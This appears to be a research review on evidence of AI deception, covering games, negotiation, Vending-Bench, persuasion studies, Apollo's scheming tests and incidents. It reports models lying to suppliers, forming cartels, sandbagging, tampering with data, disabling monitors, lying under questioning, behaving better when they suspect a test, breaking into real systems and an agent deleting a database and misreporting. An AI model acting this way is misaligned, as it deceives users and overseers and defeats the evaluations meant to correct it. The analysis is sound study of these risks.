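DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a different task. They gave a model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and its overall pattern of activity separated the cases where it made the trade from those where it refused. But the features that differed most concerned things like quantities and trading code. These features may simply have reflected that the model was writing a trade, which anyone could see by reading the answer.

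### What a game leaves out

Lying is a legitimate move in all of these games, and Olson and colleagues worry that a model which recognises a game will behave in ways that don't carry over to real jobs. Their results suggest that the effect of the setting differs between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected in 24% of fantasy missions and never in the policing story, while Gemma 3 27B defected in 15% of fantasy missions and 88% of policing ones. No fixed correction could therefore convert a propensity measured in one setting into a propensity in the other.

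The stakes are also close to zero. A model voted out as a werewolf loses one game and usually starts the next with a clean record, so it has nothing to gain by waiting. Most of the games assign the liar's role, so the model has to attempt deception even when it is likely to fail. These games can show how a model lies when it has to, but not whether a model with something to lose would hold back until its lies were good enough. *LieCraft* and Coup don't force a player to be the liar, but their stakes are still low.

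Players in these games know from the start that someone among them is lying, and often how many liars there are. Someone reading a coding agent's report usually has no such warning. Lies are therefore probably easier to detect in these games than in an agent's report, although a user who can check the agent's log has evidence that villagers don't get.

Strategy guides for Mafia and Werewolf are all over the internet, so a model may repeat a bluff that worked for someone else without being able to invent one for a new situation. A model that can detect that it is being tested might also deliberately play badly, so even a long record of poor play as a werewolf would be only moderate evidence that it could not do better.

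## Bluffing and betrayal in negotiation

Some players of hidden-role games have to mislead the others to win, but a negotiator can often do well by being honest. A buyer and a seller want different prices, yet both lose if they can't agree, so each has some reason to be trustworthy. A known liar may also lose future deals. Since negotiators bargain over things like money or territory, researchers can estimate how much a lie gained the liar.

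Suppose a buyer saves $70 by lying about a rival's price, but would lose a relationship worth $500 if the supplier found out. The lie pays if the chance of discovery is below 14%. If the two will never deal again, the lie pays no matter how likely discovery is, as long as the supplier finds out after the sale.

A model that rarely lies under these conditions may be bad at lying, may do better by being honest, or may have learned in training not to lie. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often the model lies, how much it gains by lying, and how often the other side notices.

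### CICERO's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for regions called supply centres. They negotiate in private before submitting their orders, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, combined a language model with a program that planned moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

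Meta's researchers said they had trained CICERO to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. It chose its moves first, and then its language model wrote messages to match them. But *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, reports many deceptive messages in its games. CICERO claimed to have a girlfriend, made a commitment as France that it never intended to keep, and attacked Russia as Austria despite a non-aggression agreement.

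CICERO may have made some of its broken promises sincerely, then changed its plans without telling the other player. That is misleading, but it is strategic deception only if CICERO kept quiet because the other player's false belief helped it.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how common broken promises were. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and CICERO in the remaining seats. The people knew a computer was playing. CICERO won 20 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had been no better than the people. Software compared each player's messages with the moves that player had planned before the talks and the orders they finally gave. People also marked their own lies and any incoming messages they thought were lies.

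| Sender and receiver | Messages that broke a commitment | Messages the receiver thought were lies | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 0.8% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| People to CICERO | 1.2% | not recorded | 8.6% |

The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. Still, CICERO probably broke its word less often than people did, although people suspected it twice as often. They thought 1,005 of its messages were lies, while the software found only 53 broken commitments. CICERO may have told other kinds of lies, but much of this suspicion was probably misplaced.

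People were also poor at catching each other's lies. They marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients recognised five. If the recipients had suspected people's messages at random, at the same overall rate, they would have caught about three.

CICERO gained little from talking. In 180 games between copies of the program, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres to a copy's total, and the error range included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Judging CICERO's skill at deception by its wins would have greatly overestimated it.

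### Promises by general-purpose models

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without CICERO's special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board to the models in text. They used GPT-4o to identify the promises that four models made over eight games each and compare them with the models' next orders.

The share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2, with no clear link to model size. These rates look far higher than CICERO's partly because they are shares of promises rather than of all messages.

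All four models broke most of their promises to support another player's units (66% to 76%) but far fewer of their promises to stay neutral (10% to 30%). Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most. But lack of skill could explain part of the pattern. Models often got support orders wrong, so they may sometimes have tried to help and failed, whereas a player can stay neutral by doing nothing. Models may therefore seem more honest as they get better at the game, even if their intentions stay the same.

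Breaking promises did not clearly raise scores. Kimi K2 broke the largest share of its promises and scored 40.6 on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share and scored 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

Duffy and colleagues also tested lying directly. They replayed one round of talks from a game in which every other power treated Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. Lies improved another power's attitude 11% of the time. Sincere apologies, which need no false statement, also worked much better than reason or appeals to fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command was the most effective method, working 31% of the time.

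Copies of Mistral Small played all the other powers, and a stronger model might have been harder to fool. The experiment measured how often lies worked, but not how often the other players recognised them.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

A much larger experiment, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025), compared prompts rather than models. 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth and dominance.

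Warm agents earned less per deal than dominant agents but more overall, because they reached agreement more often. For example, an agent that earns $60 per deal and closes 60% of its negotiations averages $36 per negotiation, while one that earns $50 and closes 80% averages $40. In an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating anyway.

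Vaccaro and colleagues did not count false statements, so their results don't show whether bluffing helped. But one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, sending messages that got its counterparts to reveal what they would accept. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations planned at length and kept its reasoning secret, and such secrecy is normal in bargaining and does not require deception. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent.

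Each negotiation was a single encounter, so a dissatisfied counterpart could not refuse to deal with the same agent again. In a longer relationship, prompt injection would probably have harmed its user more.

### Short games and long ones

The length of a game can change which model looks like the better deceiver. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker, a four-player game in which the winner must eventually betray an ally. A forum post of the same name describes 162 games played by four language models in January 2026.

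In games of about 17 turns, OpenAI's GPT-OSS won 67% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. In games of about 54 turns, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%. Gemini's main trick was to offer to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promise to return them, and later announce that the bank had closed.

The post concludes that simple tests underestimate the ability to deceive. That may be right, but long games also test how well a model keeps track of the board. A player that gets each turn right 99% of the time has an 84% chance of completing 17 turns without a mistake, compared with 42% for one that is right 95% of the time. Over 54 turns, the chances are 58% and 6%. This could explain why a more careful player pulls ahead in long games, though not why GPT-OSS won the short ones. A reader who played against Kimi K2, one of the other two models, found that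 it kept losing track of who had which chips, so Gemini's opponents may have been confused as much as deceived.

The post counts 107 cases, out of 15,736 decisions, in which a model's private notes contradicted what it told the others. This understates how much the models misled each other, because GPT-OSS never used the private channel and so had no notes to contradict what it said. Another reader objected that a player has to betray someone to win but doesn't have to lie, since it could make honest deals until the end.

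The other players sometimes noticed Gemini's deception. Gemini told them "You're hallucinating" 36 times, often when their objections were accurate, so noticing a deception was not enough to defeat it. When four copies of Gemini played each other, they agreed to take turns fairly and never mentioned the bank, so a developer who tested Gemini only against itself would have seen a cooperative model.

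### Lying to suppliers

Running a vending machine business is closer to the work that companies might give an AI agent. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model ran a simulated machine by emailing suppliers, researching products and delegating physical jobs such as restocking. Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, scores a model on its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version added adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a related test, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

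Models often misremember prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The table combines the reported results for several releases.

| Model | Average final balance | Deception of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | deceptive behaviour, type not specified |
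| Claude Opus 4.8 | less than Opus 4.7 | none found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | invented quotes and past prices |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | none found |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | none found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | invented quote |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | invented quote |

These reports give examples of lying instead of rates, so they can't show whether a model that lies does so more or less often than its predecessor. They do show that a model can make high profits without lying, because GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied. Profits can also rise for reasons other than better lying. Grok's average balance rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, and better ordering or pricing could explain much of the increase.

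Individual lies sometimes seemed to win large discounts. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also bought from competitors. It got a 40% price cut. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its existing supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false price, 26% less than Opus had been paying.

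The lies may have gained less than these figures suggest, because the suppliers might also have given a discount to a customer who asked honestly. Testers could check this by rerunning the simulation from the same point with an honest email, much as Duffy and colleagues replayed their round of Diplomacy.

Andon Labs could identify Opus 5.5's lie by comparing the email with earlier prices in the log, but the supplier saw only the email. Rivals in the Arena can notice deception more easily because it affects their sales. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a pact not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it accused Sol of manipulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven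 AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 itself broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

### Models that could lie but don't

Inventing a quote takes so little skill that a recent model is unlikely to be honest only because it can't lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deceptive behaviour the lab had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Less than two weeks later, the lab's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Anthropic's next model as a step back towards those earlier ones. Fable 5 lied to suppliers about competing quotes and formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed. These reversals are much more likely to come from differences in training than from a sudden loss and recovery of skill.

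The evidence on price-fixing is more direct. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every Arena game it played. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and decided against it each time, so it had recognised the opportunity. But it lied to suppliers, so whatever made it refuse to collude did not make it honest in general.

Opus 4.8 made less money than Opus 4.7, perhaps because others took advantage of it. A co-founder of Andon Labs points to this cause in a post listed by Backlist, noting that Anthropic's own report on Opus 4.8 had identified weak resistance to adversarial agents. The lower earnings are therefore not clear evidence that honesty reduces profit.

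If training stops a model from lying but leaves it able to lie, people have no attempts from which to judge how well it can lie. GPT-6 Astra could clearly run the business, but people can't tell from its record how many lies its suppliers would have believed.

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026) described how Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed small orders, haggled weakly and finished 12th. A model that suspects a test can still behave badly. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization".

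## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

The suppliers in Vending-Bench are simulated, so the discounts they gave are weak evidence that a person would have believed the same invented quotes. Persuasion experiments use real people. They measure effectiveness more than detectability, and the two differ because a lie can go unnoticed and still convince nobody. In most of these experiments, a model argues for a political opinion using whatever facts it chooses. Researchers tell the model to mislead in only a few of them.

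Researchers usually first ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then read a message or talk to a model that argues for the statement. A control group reads nothing or chats about something unrelated, and then everyone answers again. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to the model and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The model's effect is 10 points, because the other 2 points probably came from something else, such as inattention or second thoughts. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50.

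### Bigger models and better training

In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had three generations of Claude models write arguments of about 250 words on subjects where few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Each generation was more persuasive than the last, and Claude 3 Opus did about as well as human writers, who could win a bonus but were not experts in persuasion. The models were most persuasive when the prompt let them make up facts and sources.

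Making models larger may not make their single messages much more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by about 6 points. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. The best-fitting curve predicted that a model ten times larger than the biggest ones tested would move opinion by less than 1 additional point. Models that often failed to write coherent, on-topic messages persuaded nobody, and the largest models no longer made such mistakes. That may explain much of the early improvement and why it slowed.

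In a conversation, a model can answer objections, which gives it more chances to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of this kind. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction in the United States, so the benefit may depend on the setting.

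The British study also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
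| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference came from post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. The update raised persuasiveness slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger, was less persuasive than the updated GPT-4o (10.5 points compared with 11.8). So persuasiveness seems to rise slowly and fairly smoothly with size, but it can jump when a developer changes the training, even if the model keeps its name.

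People with little money can produce such a jump too. When a second model chooses the reply, the first model writes at least 12 candidates each time. The second model predicts how much each would change the listener's mind, and the listener sees only the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o from August 2024.

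More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may have been a side effect of making more claims, since the number of claims predicted persuasion and including the number of false ones did not improve the prediction. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate information, it did not become more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

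### Models against expert persuaders

In early comparisons, models were about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies published up to May 2025 and found no overall difference, although results varied a lot between settings.

Newer models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models from 2025 with a real campaign video about college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Conversations with the models raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The video lasted a minute at most, so the difference doesn't reflect skill alone. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model and Grok 4 was generally the least. The prompt to use facts, which had worked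 so well in Britain, reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13, so rankings depend on the prompt here too.

The hardest test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), matched AI against people with a record of persuading others. The models ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

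| Persuader | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

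Most of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. A person writing an email has time to research and paste in material, so they might come closer to the AI than the debaters did in live chat.

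The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for that charity for years.

These effects had mostly worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. This makes persuasion less useful for changing people's beliefs in the long run, but a deceiver who needs someone to approve a payment or a piece of code only has to be believed for a few minutes.

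It is hard to tell whether models are still becoming more persuasive. The 2026 average of 13 points is only slightly above the 11.8 that GPT-4o reached in early 2025, but the issues and prompts differed and the 2026 average includes an older model. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so post-training could already have produced another jump that the published results don't capture.

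### Persuading people of something false

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct measure of deceptive persuasion, which comes from a quiz. People answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some answered alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

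| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Paid person | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude's misleading arguments led people to get about 15 more questions wrong per 100, roughly twice as many as the paid persuaders' arguments did. People chose the wrong answer Claude argued for 46% of the time, but that figure overstates Claude's effect because they got 30% of questions wrong without any help.

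The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. Its misleading arguments reduced people's accuracy from 75% to 58%. On the types of question that both experiments used, people followed DeepSeek's wrong answers more often than the paid persuaders' wrong answers (35% compared with 28%), but they followed correct answers from both about equally often. DeepSeek v3 came out only about two months after that version of Claude, which is too short a gap to show a trend.

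A newer set of experiments covers more generations of models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The researchers let the models lie, except in one experiment where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate information.

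| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |

The three newer models all misled people more effectively than GPT-4o had. This suggests that models' ability to mislead may have increased between generations, though the newer models come from other developers and the participants were recruited separately. Models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth, except when the researchers required accuracy.

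GPT-5.2 also took part, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it had instructions to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This result reflects GPT-5.2's low propensity to mislead and can't show how persuasive its lies would have been.

Using more manipulative tactics does not always make a model better at persuading people. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained such a tactic in the first condition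 and 8.8% in the second, but the model was no more successful in the first.

When the model gave investment advice, however, instructions to manipulate made it better at strengthening opinions people already held. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Developers therefore can't estimate effectiveness by counting manipulative messages, or assume that a result from one country applies in another. DeepMind tested only one release, whereas Anthropic's early comparison covered three generations of models.

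### Do people notice, and does it matter?

People talking to a persuasive AI seem very bad at noticing when it says something false. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Listeners also felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones.

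Observers with better tools can judge the accuracy of claims much better. In the 2025 British study, a model with web search rated the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

Fact-checking is less useful against a model that misleads with true statements. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in a conspiracy theory still rose by 11.5 points when the model argued for it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than any other model, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with over 80% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. To catch this kind of deception, an observer has to judge what the true statements imply together and what the model has left out.

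Knowing that the source is an AI doesn't seem to protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People in DeepMind's finance and health tests knew they were trying an AI service, and the model still changed some of their minds. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent AI users were harder.

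Catching an AI in a specific falsehood has a clearer effect. In the quiz, some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who caught a human persuader this way did not become more cautious. Claude's overall advantage over the paid persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point with each question.

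This learning depended on people already knowing some of the answers. They also had many chances to catch the persuader, because half of its arguments were for wrong answers. An AI that gave good advice for months and lied only when it mattered would give its users far less practice at spotting lies.

Telling people exactly how an AI misled them works even better. After GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief in the theory fell to about 3 points below where it had started. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief fell to about 6 points below the starting level. But the researchers knew that the model had been misleading and corrected it straight afterwards, while someone whom an AI deceives at work may never get a correction.

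### Strangers with no expertise

Almost all of these experiments involve a single conversation of a few minutes with an unfamiliar AI. A person who works with the same AI every day may come to trust it because its advice is usually good, or may learn where it tends to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. If so, the fading they measured would be much less reassuring.

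The listeners were also ordinary members of the public, while an AI trying to hide a mistake from its overseers would have to persuade engineers or auditors who know the subject. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which is weak evidence that knowledge helps people resist persuasion. But the better-informed group knew only somewhat more about British politics than the rest. They were not specialists and had no records to check the AI's claims against.

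## Deception caught in laboratory tests and in deployed systems

In persuasion experiments and hidden-role games, models mostly mislead people because someone asked them to. Cases where a model deceives without being asked are better evidence of where current models stand. Some come from tests that give a model a reason to deceive and let it choose whether to do so, and others come from real work, where nobody deliberately gave the model such a reason.

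### Apollo Research's scheming tests

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the first broad set of such tests in December 2024. The organisation says a model is "scheming" when it secretly pursues an aim that its developer or user doesn't share. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave each model a goal, some files and tools. While working, the model found out that its developer wanted something else or planned to replace it. It could then object openly, comply, or secretly work against the developer.

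Five models, including o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, schemed in at least one of the six tests, though often at low rates. OpenAI reported that o1 tampered with data to protect its goal in 19% of runs and tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5%. Many of the prompts told models to pursue their goal at all costs, so these figures are weak evidence of how often o1 would scheme in ordinary use.

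*Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which some models deliberately did badly without being given a goal in the prompt. They had inferred that a high score would lead to training that removed their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of arithmetic questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. Anyone who compares the two scores can see that something is wrong, but a tester who saw only the second score would conclude that the model was poor at arithmetic.

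Apollo's researchers also questioned models about what they had done. After scheming, o1 answered deceptively more than 85% of the time, often over several rounds of questions. If its answers were independent of each other, ten questions would produce at least one honest answer about 80% of the time. This would help only if the questioner could recognise the honest answer. Apollo could, because it had a record of the model's actions.

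Apollo and OpenAI later tried to train the behaviour away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself reduced covert action.

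Suspicion alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. If o3 never acted covertly when it suspected a test, and training had not changed its behaviour the rest of the time, it would have had to suspect a test in at least 97% of runs. The training probably did make the models behave better, but the tests can't show by how much.

### Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish a model's test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's cards from May 2025 to February 2026 show that tests caught deception less often over time but also became harder to interpret.

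Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for the first of these cards. The model sometimes repeated its lies when questioned, and it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it.

Four months later, Apollo found much less deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in 58% of Apollo's scenarios, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with at most 22% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rate of deception.

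Tests can understate how often a model deceives if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model deceives in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 22% of the time, testers will see deception in 7.8% of runs. If it suspects one 58% of the time, they will see it in 4.2%. The measured rate nearly halves, although the model would deceive just as often in real use. Testers can't simply correct for this by counting how often a model mentions tests, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

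Researchers can also suppress the internal activity linked to a model's awareness of being tested and see how it behaves. Duan and colleagues recommend this, and Anthropic tried it on Sonnet 4.5. Some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, which is better evidence that awareness affects the results than the model's remarks are.

By February 2026, Apollo had done early testing of Claude Opus 4.6 and seen no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without a lot of further work. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how much the model's awareness of tests weakened the evidence that it was aligned.

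Awareness of being tested does not rise with every release. In trials by British government researchers, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, though it could still tell tests from real use when they asked.

### Break-ins on the real internet

In 2026, it turned out that a misconfiguration had given models in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests access to the real internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems. In its September assessment, Anthropic found two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

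The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. The model's reasoning contained repeated statements that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

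In several experiments, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and added clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

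The last result suggests that the model adjusted its answers to its audience, as a strategic deceiver would. But its answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and measurements of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that it doubted its own statements. It may have come to believe its explanation because it was convenient. Whether or not the model was being strategic, its false explanation misled people for weeks and would have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors.

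The absence of concealment in Anthropic's four incidents was not a stable trait of Mythos 5. In a separate exercise run by AISI, the model invented people to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user identified the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and publicly blamed a mistake.

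In Anthropic's reconstruction of the break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. This is harder to settle because the newer models remarked that their surroundings were simulated.

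### False reports about ordinary work

Some deployed agents have misreported their work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data and misreported the results of software tests. The claim about restoring the data may have been an honest mistake, but a user who believed the claim would have lost the data.

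Models sometimes defend false claims about their own actions by making up more details. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research group Transluce found that o3 claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. When users questioned this, it invented details, including a laptop it said it had used. The claim was quite plausible to anyone who didn't know which tools the model had, though that knowledge made it easy to expose.

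METR examined a wider collection of incidents, some of which AI companies disclosed to it privately, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions", either to complete the task or to make it look complete. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents were also noticeably weaker at stealth and at predicting opponents than at engineering. These findings are roughly what one would expect during the window, when systems often attempt deception but are not yet good at avoiding detection.

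### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

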